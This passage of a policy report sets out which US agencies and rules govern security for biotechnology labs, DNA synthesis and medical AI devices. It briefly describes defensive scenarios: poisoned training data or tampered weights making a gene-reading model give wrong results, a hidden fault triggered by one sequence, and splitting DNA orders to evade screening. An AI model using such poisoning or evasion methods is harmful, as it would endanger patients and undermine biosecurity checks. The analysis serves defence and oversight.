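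If the answer to all five is yes, officials should recommend a new sector. The study called for testing a "Bioeconomy Sector" in this way but did not recommend creating one.

The second question is probably the hardest for biotechnology. Most sectors group organisations that provide the same thing, such as energy or water, whereas biotechnology is a set of methods for making many different things. A vaccine maker and a biofuel refinery may both grow cells in tanks, but a shortage of vaccines and a shortage of fuel are different emergencies. However, information technology also serves the whole economy and has its own sector. The study also warned that too many sectors could fragment the government's efforts, and noted that the number of sectors in the United States was already well above the average for countries in a 2018 survey.

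DHS sent the study to President Biden in November 2021 and later to Congress, according to the White House's *Letter from the President to Select Congressional Leadership* (2022). Biden endorsed the study's recommendations. NSM-22 then supplied the missing definition of a sector, as a collection of assets or organisations that provide or enable a common function, but it did not add the bioeconomy to the list of sectors.

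### BIO-ISAC and Health-ISAC

Industry has partly filled the gap with Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). Health-ISAC serves health organisations such as hospitals and drug makers, while the Bioeconomy ISAC (BIO-ISAC) serves biotechnology more broadly. ISACs generally run operations centres, hold practice exercises and send their members warnings and advice. In November 2021, for example, BIO-ISAC published a warning about an attack on vaccine manufacturing that it called Tardigrade.

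Membership in an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) lets a laboratory learn from attacks on others before the same attackers reach it. A hospital genomics laboratory could reasonably join Health-ISAC for threats to hospitals and BIO-ISAC for threats to laboratory equipment. Neither is a regulator or a sector lead, and joining does not relieve a member of any legal duty.

An industry can have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) without being its own critical infrastructure sector. Space companies, for example, founded one in 2019. But an ISAC needs members who take part. The food and agriculture ISAC closed in 2008 because too few companies used it, and it did not return under that name until 2023, as part of the information technology industry's ISAC.

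Companies may also hesitate to share details of an attack with the government if doing so exposes them to lawsuits. A 2015 law gives them some protection, but it lapsed in September 2025, and Congress revived it only until 30 September 2026. A company should check whether the law is still in force before relying on it.

### A procedure and four cases

An organisation can work out its own position in five steps.

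1. Write down what the organisation supplies and who would suffer if it stopped, then choose the sector that fits best. Nobody else may do this for it. CISA's proposed reporting rule, for instance, expects companies to identify their own sector.
2. Find the sector lead in NSM-22 or its successor. If two sectors fit, ask both leads which would take charge after an attack.
3. List separately every body that can impose a rule, such as a product regulator, a research funder or a customer with a contract. It may not be the sector lead.
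4. List the bodies that only advise, including CISA in most cases and any relevant ISAC.
5. Go through the inventory of systems and mark whatever none of these bodies covers. The organisation should make a member of its own staff responsible for each marked item.

The table applies the first, second, fourth and fifth steps to four organisations. The third step depends on the rules for each setting. "Nobody named" means the sector system assigns no clear lead, though another law or a contract may apply.

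| Organisation | Who leads | Who merely advises | Where nobody is named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital genomics laboratory | HHS | CISA, Health-ISAC, BIO-ISAC | The accuracy of outside models and data |
| University protein-design group | Depends on the project; possibly the Department of Education for the campus | CISA, BIO-ISAC | Research that does not yet serve any sector |
| Contract vaccine manufacturer | HHS | CISA, Health-ISAC, BIO-ISAC | The transfer of digital designs from customer to factory |
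| Start-up that only trains models | DHS, through CISA, as for other software developers | BIO-ISAC | The biological risks of its weights and training data |

The responsible agency is clearest for the hospital, because patient care is the core of the health sector. Responsibility is harder to assign for what the hospital brings in from outside. If a federal agency runs a genetic database that the laboratory uses, CISA can order that agency to fix its computers, but the order would not establish whether the database's entries are correct.

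For the university group, the lead agency may depend on the project. The Illinois team's feed enzyme suggests the food and agriculture sector, but the team designs enzymes and does not produce food. If it used the same robots to design a medicine, it would fit better in the health sector, which includes related research. The university itself might fall under an education subsector that the government created in 2006 under the Department of Education. NSM-22 does not list subsectors, so the university should ask, before an attack happens, whether that arrangement still applies.

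Drug making falls under the healthcare and public health sector, so the vaccine manufacturer belongs there rather than in critical manufacturing, which mainly supplies industries such as transport, defence, electricity and construction. If the factory also supplies the armed forces, the Department of Defense may be a second lead agency. CISA's CyberSentry programme monitors participants' networks, including their operational technology, for threats. The manufacturer could ask to join, though the 2026 budget request would have cut the programme's funding from $20 million to $5 million.

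The start-up formally has a lead agency, CISA, because the information technology sector includes software developers. CISA also advises the company but has no general power to make it protect its model weights. The proposed reporting rule might not apply either. It would cover companies above a certain size and those that meet criteria for their sector, such as supplying certain technology to the federal government, so a small company that sells protein models only to drug makers could fall outside it.

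## Duties of US research laboratories

A sector lead can advise a research laboratory, but most binding rules come from the agencies that control dangerous organisms or pay for research. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) finds no single federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, beyond the Federal Select Agent Program. That program covers only certain organisms and toxins, and everything else depends on narrower laws, guidance and self-governance.

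A laboratory with a biological AI system should check the rules on listed organisms, high-risk research, controlled genomic data and DNA orders, in that order. Officials wrote most of these rules to control organisms or protect patients' privacy, so the laboratory also has to work out whether each one covers its computers and models.

### Listed organisms and toxins

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health service (APHIS) jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates "select agents" such as Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) requires anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent to have a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies. A certificate lasts up to three years and covers specific agents and activities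 at one location.

Registration brings computer-security duties. Each registered laboratory must write a security plan, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.11 Security* lists what the plan must do about information systems:

- isolate the systems that manage security for the registered rooms from outside networks, or admit only authorized users
- give each user only the files, equipment and applications that the user's role requires
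- guard against malicious code in the systems that control entry to those rooms or hold the required records
- patch operating systems and applications regularly
- provide backup security in case entry controls, cameras or record systems fail.

These are the Department of Agriculture's rules. The program's guidance cites matching provisions in the rules for human and plant agents.

The program defines information security as protecting the integrity, confidentiality and availability of information, which correspond to the three forms of attack (corruption, theft and shutdown). But most of the duties concern the computers that control physical access to stored agents and toxins. The limit on users' access is the broadest duty because it covers all "select agent and toxin related information". That could plausibly include a model that a registered laboratory trained on its own experiments with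 a listed virus.

The information-security rules do not mention laboratory robots, ventilation controllers or AI models. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Information Systems Security Controls Guidance* (2012), last revised in 2017, gives passwords, inventory access logs and entry logbooks as examples of what to protect. The physical requirements are much more specific. A laboratory that holds foot-and-mouth disease virus needs four security barriers and on-site armed guards who can respond within five minutes.

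The rules at least make clear who is responsible for compliance and who oversees it. Each laboratory must appoint a Responsible Official, who ensures compliance and should work with the IT department on the computer requirements. The laboratory must review its security plan and hold a drill every year. Staff with access to select agents must immediately tell the Responsible Official about any sign that someone has altered the inventory records. Before issuing a certificate, CDC or APHIS can require the laboratory to submit its security plan and undergo an inspection. Where a laboratory must also vet its staff's suitability, inspectors review the plan and the vetting records and interview staff, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

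A laboratory that holds no listed agent does not have to register or follow these rules. The list includes some DNA and RNA, such as genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. The regulations define synthetic nucleic acids as molecules, so a computer file containing the same sequence, and a model that could generate it, appear to fall outside the program. Small amounts of some toxins are also exempt. A research group can hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering, although it must check and document who receives any it passes on.

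The Illinois team that redesigned a feed enzyme would therefore probably have no duties under the program, no matter how valuable its data is or how vulnerable its robots are.

### High-risk research that begins on a computer

In July 2026 the White House issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced a 2024 policy on research that could be used to cause harm. The new policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This is research that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society. If a project only has the potential to do this, an independent national review body must assess it before a federal agency can fund it. The policy also bars funding for life-science research in countries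 of concern, or abroad by institutions or individuals of concern.

The policy applies when researchers propose to make or modify an agent that meets the definition, even if a model produced the design. It does not prohibit work done only on a computer, including building models or designing new forms of biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved.

The policy sets no security requirements for purely computational projects, and there is a reasonable case for this exemption. The Congressional Research Service points out that someone has to synthesise and test an AI-generated design to find out whether it is useful. A ban on computational work would also catch much ordinary drug design. But a thief can copy a dangerous design that nobody has built, and its owner cannot get it back. The policy also lists an "information hazard" among the harms that research could cause. Instead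 of setting requirements for computational projects, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology.

The policy's definition of life-science research includes bioinformatics, and anyone applying for federal life-science funding, including computational researchers, must state in writing whether the project meets the gain-of-function definitions. A protein-design group would normally answer no, but the national review body may audit up to a quarter of these negative answers each year. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), as saying that the whole biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks.

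The policy addresses cybersecurity mainly through the risk mitigation plan, which a project needs if it might involve dangerous gain-of-function work. The plan's safeguards include "stringent cybersecurity practices", but the policy does not define "stringent". The national review body must include cybersecurity experts, but the institution's own review entity, which checks at least once a year that researchers are following the plan, needs only five members with expertise in life science. A committee of biologists could easily end up judging a university's network security, so adding a security specialist would be sensible.

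A funder can penalize an institution by revoking its current awards immediately and barring it from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Funding agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions, which have until 16 January 2027 to set up review entities and appoint a contact for gain-of-function research. In a late July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH said it was working on implementation. An earlier suspension of potential gain-of-function work continues until the guidance and the new reviews are in place, so researchers should ask their funder what applies now.

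### Controlled-access genomes

NIH holds genetic and health data from many research participants but does not publish the more sensitive records. A researcher has to apply for access to them, and the researcher's institution signs an agreement that limits who may use the data and for what purpose.

Since January 2025, NIH has required institutions that sign or renew these agreements to attest that their computers meet NIST Special Publication 800-171, a standard for protecting sensitive government information on systems outside the government. An institution that keeps the data with a cloud company must attest that the company's system meets the standard too. A laboratory that only analyses genomes can therefore have stricter computer-security duties than one that grows bacteria.

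In a 2025 notice, NIH also told users not to share generative AI models trained on controlled-access data, because such models can reveal parts of that data. A laboratory that hopes to publish its model weights should settle this with NIH before training. NIH's access terms sometimes change, so the laboratory should check the agreement it signed.

These conditions protect the privacy of the people in the dataset. They do not make anyone responsible for checking that the records are correct. They also do not cover public databases, including those of the protein sequences used to train ESM-2, or laboratory robots that never handle the data. Enforcement relies heavily on the institution's own attestation, so weak security might go unnoticed until an incident or audit exposed it.

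The security terms are useful partly because they apply to anyone who obtains access to the data, including a company with no federal grant.

### DNA orders

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, issued on 5 November 2026, governs how federally funded laboratories buy made-to-order DNA and RNA. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes the policy's predecessor, which was also a condition of funding. That framework relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for their own screening, and the new policy adds outside checks.

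The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explain how it will work:

1. NIST writes the screening standards, maintains the list of dangerous sequences and tests the screeners, which are the services that check orders.
2. Suppliers send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) to a screener that NIST has verified. They also check who the customer is, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.
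3. HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, publishes a list of "Adherent Suppliers" that meet the requirements.
4. Laboratories with federal life-science funding, including those that receive it through another institution, buy only from suppliers on the list. This applies to benchtop synthesisers as well as to DNA and RNA.

The duties will take full effect in October 2027. An institution that violates them can lose its funding for up to five years, and one researcher's purchase can count as a violation by the whole institution. A university would be wise to send all such purchases through one office that checks the list.

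Unusually for NIST, its tests will have force, because a screener that fails them cannot serve the federally funded market. Running them is a large job, and the policy makes it "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that the money would arrive, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays a report in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that a determined person could still get around the length threshold by splitting an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace old ones but does not require them to.

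The policy mainly guards against misuse, but it also helps against some attacks. A new benchtop synthesiser must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies. An intruder who took over the machine would therefore still face screening, unless the screening software was flawed. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024), a guide to the earlier framework, also told makers of synthesis equipment to take cybersecurity measures. A buyer should ask what measures its supplier takes now.

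Screening will not detect ordinary sabotage. If an intruder changes an enzyme gene into a different harmless sequence, the screener should approve the order because it is safe to make, and the laboratory will receive the wrong DNA. To catch the change, the laboratory has to compare the order with its original design, and preferably sequence the DNA when it arrives.

The Congressional Research Service observes that the policy puts its duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models or biological design tools. A supplier that flags a dangerous sequence designed with an AI model has to report the order, but the model's developer has no matching duty under the policy. A developer that buys DNA with a federal grant has to use a listed supplier, but only because it is a customer.

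### When a robot runs a corrupted protocol

Suppose a university researcher sends a protocol to a commercial cloud laboratory, and someone alters one step so that the robot adds too little of an ingredient. The change may ruin the samples or produce wrong but believable results. The researcher, the university, the laboratory's owner and the software supplier could each blame one of the others.

The rules described above answer the question only in particular circumstances, and no federal rule appears to settle it in general. The Congressional Research Service mentions cloud laboratories as a use of AI but identifies no rule written for them.

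If a cloud laboratory holds a select agent, its registered owner is accountable to CDC or APHIS, wherever the remote user is. The security rule restricts access to approved individuals but does not mention remote experiments. Before letting a remote user control a robot that handles a select agent, the owner should therefore ask the Federal Select Agent Program whether that user needs approval.

If federally funded work might be dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher and the university answer to the funder. They would still have to follow the risk mitigation plan if they hired a cloud laboratory. If the cloud laboratory makes DNA, the screening rules may apply to it as a supplier. The 2024 framework included cloud laboratories and biofoundries (automated facilities that build and test organisms) among DNA providers, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Federally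 funded users should ask whether a laboratory that makes DNA for them expects to join the new list.

These rules usually wouldn't cover an altered protocol for a harmless enzyme. Contracts and ordinary negligence law would then determine who pays for the damage, and no government inspector would have checked the arrangements beforehand. The table gives a judgement of who would probably be responsible, depending on where the tampering happened.

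| Where someone altered the protocol | Who could best have prevented it | What would probably decide who pays |
|---|---|---|
| In the researcher's account, using a stolen password | The researcher and the university | The cloud laboratory's terms of use |
| In a public repository, before the researcher downloaded it | The repository, or the researcher who ran the file without checking it | Possibly nothing beyond the researcher's own institution, because free software usually comes without a warranty |
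| In the scheduling software | The software vendor | The vendor's licence, which may limit what it owes |
| On the robot or the computer beside it | The laboratory's owner | The owner's contract with the user |

A real case may fall into more than one row. The Ben-Gurion team's attack on PCR testing exploited both software vulnerabilities and a weakness in the standard laboratory procedure, so the software vendor and the laboratory could each fairly blame the other.

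The parties can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance who checks the instructions and who keeps the records. One simple check uses a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. The researcher sends the code separately from the instructions, and the laboratory recalculates it just before the robot starts to confirm that it matches. This would reveal a change made in transit, but not one made before the researcher calculated the code. It also would not help if an intruder controlled the robot itself. To cover that case, the laboratory needs a log of what the robot actually did, stored where the intruder cannot edit it.

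Records matter even more when a model generates the instructions. GPT-5's work with Ginkgo involved too many reaction mixtures for a person to read closely. Without a secure copy of the model's instructions, nobody could later tell whether an unusual mixture came from the model or from a saboteur.

### The same work with public or private money

Some of a laboratory's duties depend on who funds it. The table compares a university that receives federal life-science funding with a start-up that does the same work but has only private investors.

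| Rule | Federally funded university | Privately funded start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules | Apply if it holds a listed agent | The same |
| July 2026 research policy | Must assess all its life-science research, including privately funded projects | "Strongly encouraged" to run equivalent oversight; failure may affect later federal funding or contracts |
| NIH controlled-access conditions | Apply if it uses the data | The same |
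| November 2026 screening policy | Must buy from listed suppliers once the duty takes effect | May buy from any supplier, though many screen all orders voluntarily |

If both organisations wanted to make a virus spread more easily, the university would have to stop and notify its funder within 24 hours, and it could lose its grants. The July policy would not require the start-up to stop, though the select agent rules would still apply if the virus was on the list.

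If both were improving a feed enzyme with a protein model and a robot, their duties would differ much less. The university would have to complete the gain-of-function assessment and buy its DNA from a listed supplier. None of the four rules would require either organisation to protect its model weights, check its training data for tampering or secure its robot. A grant or contract might add such requirements, but an attacker could find the same weaknesses at both. For attacks on biological AI systems, the difference between public and private laboratories' duties matters less than the shortage of security duties for either.

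A start-up can also move from one column to the other by accepting a federal life-science grant. The July policy then requires it to assess all of its life-science research, not only the funded project. It also becomes subject to the purchasing rule, even if the money comes through a university partner. A founder has reason to weigh these duties before applying for a small grant.

### Speed against reach

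Supporters of funding conditions argue that these conditions can take effect quickly. The White House can change the terms of future grants without waiting for Congress, and agencies can write the new terms into awards within months. This speed is an advantage because AI models improve every few months. By contrast, the government has not amended the select agent security rule quoted above since 2018.

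Funding conditions can also influence companies that receive no grants. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that making screening a condition of all federal research funding related to synthesis would rapidly spread screening through the market. A DNA company that wants university customers has to screen their orders, and it may find it simpler to screen everyone's, as Esvelt hopes companies will. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects the effect to reach other countries, because foreign suppliers that want to sell in the American market may adopt its requirements.

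In May 2025, the president ordered agencies to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework. The replacement came 15 months after the order's deadline, and until then laboratories had to plan around a framework that was already due to be revised or replaced. A later administration can change the new policy just as freely. ARI had warned that such "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken companies' incentive to invest in screening, and it asked Congress to put the requirement into law.

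The more serious objection is that funding conditions do not cover private laboratories. The screening policy includes a hope that its standards will extend to all orders, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative finds no mechanism for achieving this. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for better checks, and they can undercut those that do. The White House similarly acknowledges in its July policy that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research at every US organisation would require further legislation.

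This objection matters less where public and private laboratories buy from the same companies. DNA makers serve both, so a condition on university purchases can improve the screening of private orders. Similarly, if funders required grant holders to buy laboratory robots with better security, manufacturers would probably sell the same robots to start-ups. Purchasing conditions would not extend the July policy's reviews to start-ups, because universities carry out those reviews themselves instead of buying them from a supplier that also serves start-ups.

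## Duties in US healthcare

Two federal security rules cover hospitals and their suppliers but not most research laboratories. The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals to protect electronic patient data. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires companies to build security into many of the medical devices they sell, which can include AI software. Both rules apply whether or not the organisation takes federal research money.

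### The maker and the hospital

When a hospital buys an AI tool that reads a patient's BRCA1 gene and reports whether a change in it is harmful, the manufacturer can repair the code, but the hospital decides who logs in and which network the tool connects to. The FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), describes device security as a responsibility that manufacturers share with healthcare facilities, providers and patients. The law divides that responsibility more sharply, since Section 524B applies to whoever asks the FDA for permission to sell the device, while the hospital's security duties come mostly from HIPAA.

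| Task | Who has to do it | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Find flaws in the tool and issue patches | Maker | Section 524B |
| Install the patches | Hospital | HIPAA, as part of reducing risks to patient data |
| Decide which staff can use the tool | Hospital | HIPAA |
| Protect patient data on the maker's cloud service | Maker and hospital | HIPAA |
| Check accuracy before using the tool in a laboratory test | Hospital laboratory | The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), which set quality rules for laboratories that test patients |

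The division stops working when a maker ends support for a product that hospitals still use. The FDA recommends that makers publish end-of-support dates and agree in advance how the risk will pass to the user. A hospital should ask for that date before it buys, because nobody will patch the device after support ends.

### The HIPAA Security Rule

The HIPAA Security Rule applies to health plans, the clearinghouses that process claims, and healthcare providers that bill electronically, including almost every hospital. It also applies to their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them. An AI company is normally a business associate if it receives patients' gene sequences on its own servers, but normally not if it sells software for the hospital to run and never sees the data.

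These organisations must protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic health information that can identify a patient. The rule requires them to analyse the risks to that information and reduce those risks to a reasonable level. They must also appoint a security official, limit each person's access, record activity on their systems, keep backups and sign contracts with their business associates.

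Some measures, including encryption, are "addressable", meaning an organisation can use an alternative, or do without, if it records why the measure would not be reasonable in its circumstances. This flexibility suits a rule that covers both small clinics and national insurers, but it makes violations harder to identify. The HHS Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints and breaches and can impose fines.

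The HIPAA Security Rule does not mention AI, but it covers a biological AI system to the extent that the system contains or handles patient data. A protein model trained only on public sequences contains none, so its weights fall outside the rule even when a hospital owns them. Weights trained on patients' records are harder to classify, because they may reveal some of those records. When HHS proposed an overhaul of the rule in January 2025, it said HIPAA protects patient information in AI training data and prediction models that a covered organisation maintains.

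The overhaul would remove most of the flexibility. Organisations would have to encrypt patient data and use multi-factor authentication, with few exceptions. They would also have to scan for vulnerabilities every six months, be able to restore critical systems within 72 hours, and keep an inventory of the technology that handles patient data, including AI software. *HIPAA Security Rule* (2025), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, told clients to prepare for a potentially "transformational" change.

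The government has moved the projected date for that change from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the HIPAA Security Rule overhaul as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) takes the new date as a sign that HHS has not abandoned the project, but warns that such dates are only projections. The existing rule remains in force, according to Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026). A hospital could still adopt the proposed inventory now. It is cheap compared with the other measures and would require the hospital to record which AI models it uses.

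### Section 524B and device security

Congress passed section 524B (*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code) in December 2022. It applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that includes software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, so a USB port is enough, even if the maker never intended anyone to connect the device to a network.

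A company that wants to sell a cyber device must do the following:

- give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including coordinated disclosure (telling those who can fix a flaw before making it public)
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- release patches on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks
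- give the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device.

The bill of materials can save a hospital a lot of time when researchers find a flaw in a common piece of software, because the hospital can search its lists to see which devices contain that software. However, the statute only requires the maker to give the list to the FDA. The FDA's guidance only recommends sharing it with hospitals, so a hospital that wants the list should require it in the purchase contract. The statute also doesn't cover training data, so a list could name every software library in a gene-reading tool without revealing which database its model was trained on.

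The FDA can refuse to authorise a device if its maker does not show that the device is reasonably secure. After sale, a maker that fails to maintain the required processes or provide patches violates federal law. These powers are much stronger than CISA's, but they depend on the maker applying to the FDA.

The FDA's cybersecurity requirements also miss many older devices. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that section 524B does not cover applications submitted before 29 March 2023. It applies to an older device only once the maker plans a change that needs FDA review. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) pointed out that the FDA's 2025 guidance did not explain how devices too old to patch could comply. The agency still has its general powers over unsafe devices of any age, but a hospital cannot assume that a machine bought in 2020 came with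 a security plan.

### AI devices that change after approval

The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most are for radiology, cardiology and neurology. The agency traditionally judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same. But AI developers expect to retrain their models, and filing a new application for every update would be slow.

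Congress allowed makers of medical devices to submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The guidance also explains which changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

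The FDA reviews a device's security under Section 524B when the maker submits an application, so an update that doesn't require a new application doesn't get a new security review. The maker must still keep the device secure and patch it, but the FDA would not routinely examine the retrained model before patients depended on it.

An update that does go to the FDA may receive only a light security review. The February 2026 guidance lets makers submit shorter security documents for changes that are unlikely to affect cybersecurity, such as a change to an algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections alone. This is less suitable for a retrained model than for ordinary software, where a new formula does not give an intruder a new way in. Poisoned training data, as in the University of Texas experiments, can change a model's answers without changing its structure.

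The FDA reviews a device's performance as well as its security, and a good change control plan would include tests that catch crude data poisoning. FDA reviewers also seem aware of the problem. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in the agency's security questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. But this is one law firm's experience with its clients, and a reviewer's question is a weaker safeguard than a published requirement.

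More detailed guidance may follow. The FDA issued a draft on managing AI devices throughout their life in January 2025, and MedTech Dive reported that the head of the agency's device centre has said it plans a final version. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Regulation of generative AI is at an earlier stage. The Congressional Research Service found no sign, as of June 2026, that the FDA had authorised a generative AI device, and in August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess such devices and monitor them after sale.

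In the meantime, a hospital can ask a maker to announce each model update and say where the new training data came from. It can also test the model after every update on a private set of cases with known answers. These tests would reveal a general loss of accuracy, but probably not a hidden fault that only one unusual sequence triggers.

### Does privacy law protect a correct answer?

HIPAA's Security Rule protects the "integrity" of data, which means that nobody has altered or destroyed it without authority. A record that was wrong from the start can still meet this definition.

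If an intruder edits a stored report from the BRCA1 tool so that "harmful" becomes "harmless", or alters the patient's sequence before the tool reads it, the hospital has lost the integrity of patient data, and the Office for Civil Rights can ask whether its safeguards were adequate. If someone instead poisoned the data that the maker used to train the tool, the tool could read a genuine sequence and still produce a wrong report, which the hospital would store securely and send to the right doctor. In that case nobody has altered or disclosed any patient data, so the hospital has probably complied with HIPAA in full.

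An attack on the model's weights inside the hospital falls between these cases. The weights may contain no patient data, but altering them corrupts every report the tool later creates. A careful risk analysis under HIPAA should include that possibility. It is less clear that the Office for Civil Rights could penalize a hospital for leaving it out, because the rule protects patient information and the intruder changed the weights.

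HIPAA's Privacy Rule lets patients ask for corrections to their records. This helps with errors they can spot, such as a wrong date of birth, but is little use against an incorrect genetic result that looks plausible, because the patient has no reason to question it.

Other rules address accuracy more directly. The FDA considers whether a device is safe and effective before it goes on sale. CLIA requires a laboratory to check a test's performance before reporting patients' results and to run quality controls afterwards. A saboteur who knew which control samples a laboratory used could try to corrupt a model without changing its results on those samples, but these checks are still more likely than a privacy audit to expose the corruption. A hospital that assigns AI security entirely to its privacy office will probably overlook the accuracy of the results.

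### Where the rules stop

Many genetic tests never go through FDA review because they are laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and uses itself, often by combining a commercial sequencer with its own analysis software. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to regulate these tests as medical devices, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025, and the agency withdrew it that September. The laboratory therefore does not have to submit the test to the FDA, and section 524B does not require it to write a security plan or list its software. HIPAA still protects the patient's data, and CLIA still covers the test's accuracy.

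AI that a hospital builds for its own patients is in a similar position, though the law is less settled. The FDA regulates software that meets the legal definition of a device. Congress excluded from that definition administrative software, patient records and some tools that advise clinicians, provided the clinician can independently review the reasons for the advice. A gene-reading model whose reasons clinicians cannot review would probably not qualify for that last exclusion. But a hospital that never sells its model may not apply to the FDA at all, and section 524B has no effect without an application. The hospital is then both maker and user, and no outside body has to examine the model's security, so the hospital should at least make someone other than the developers responsible for reviewing it.

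Consumer genetics companies usually fall outside HIPAA because they sell directly to customers and do not act as healthcare providers or insurers. Consumer protection and state privacy statutes applied when intruders obtained information on about 6.9 million 23andMe customers in 2023. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about security or treats their data carelessly. The FDA reviews some health tests sold to consumers, so a company outside HIPAA can still have duties under FDA device rules for one of its products.

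Research copies of patient data also lose HIPAA's protection when a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifying detail, such as names and addresses. The hospital can then share the remaining data freely. The list does not expressly include DNA sequences, so the same genome could be covered by HIPAA on the hospital's server but not on a university's, even though genomes are difficult to anonymize. If the data came through NIH's controlled-access system, the NIST security standard described earlier applies. Otherwise, the recipient's duties may depend on its agreement with the hospital. A hospital that expects the data to be used to train a model should specify in that agreement who protects the model's weights.

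### Illumina's gene sequencers

Two software vulnerabilities in gene sequencers made by Illumina, a California company, show how several agencies can act on one problem without any of them handling all of it. Illumina reported the vulnerabilities to CISA in 2023. One let the software accept connections from any network address, and the other gave it more control over the machine than it needed. CISA's *Illumina Universal Copy Service* scored the first at 10.0, the maximum severity, and said an attacker could exploit it remotely with little difficulty.

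Illumina notified its customers on 5 April 2023 and provided a patch. On 27 April the FDA wrote to healthcare providers. The FDA's *Illumina Cybersecurity Vulnerability Affecting the Universal Copy Service Software May Present Risks* (2023) warned that an intruder could take control of a machine and change its results or stop it from producing any. Neither the FDA nor Illumina had received any reports of this happening. In July the FDA classified Illumina's action as a Class II recall, the middle of three levels.

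Some of the affected machines were labelled for research only and not for diagnosis, but the FDA acknowledged that some laboratories might be using them for diagnosis anyway. Illumina sent research customers a separate notice, so a clinic using a research machine had to recognise that the warning mattered to its patients.

The Justice Department became involved through a different law, the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal payment. Private citizens can also sue on the government's behalf, and Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director, sued the company this way. In July 2025 Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million, of which Lenore received $1.9 million, according to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*.

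The government alleged that Illumina sold federal agencies sequencers with vulnerable software between February 2016 and September 2023, without an adequate security programme. It also alleged that the company falsely said its software met international and NIST security standards. The settlement resolved these allegations without any finding of liability. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the government considered the claims false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine.

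The agencies had different powers. CISA could publish technical advice but could not make a laboratory follow it. The FDA could oversee a recall. The Justice Department could recover money, but only because federal agencies had bought the machines. A private hospital with the same sequencer had no share in the settlement and would have needed its own claim against Illumina. Section 524B played little part because it took effect only a week before Illumina's notice and did not cover applications already submitted. The case also gives voluntary NIST standards some legal force, since a company that falsely tells a federal customer it has adopted one risks legal action.

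### The attack on Boston Scientific

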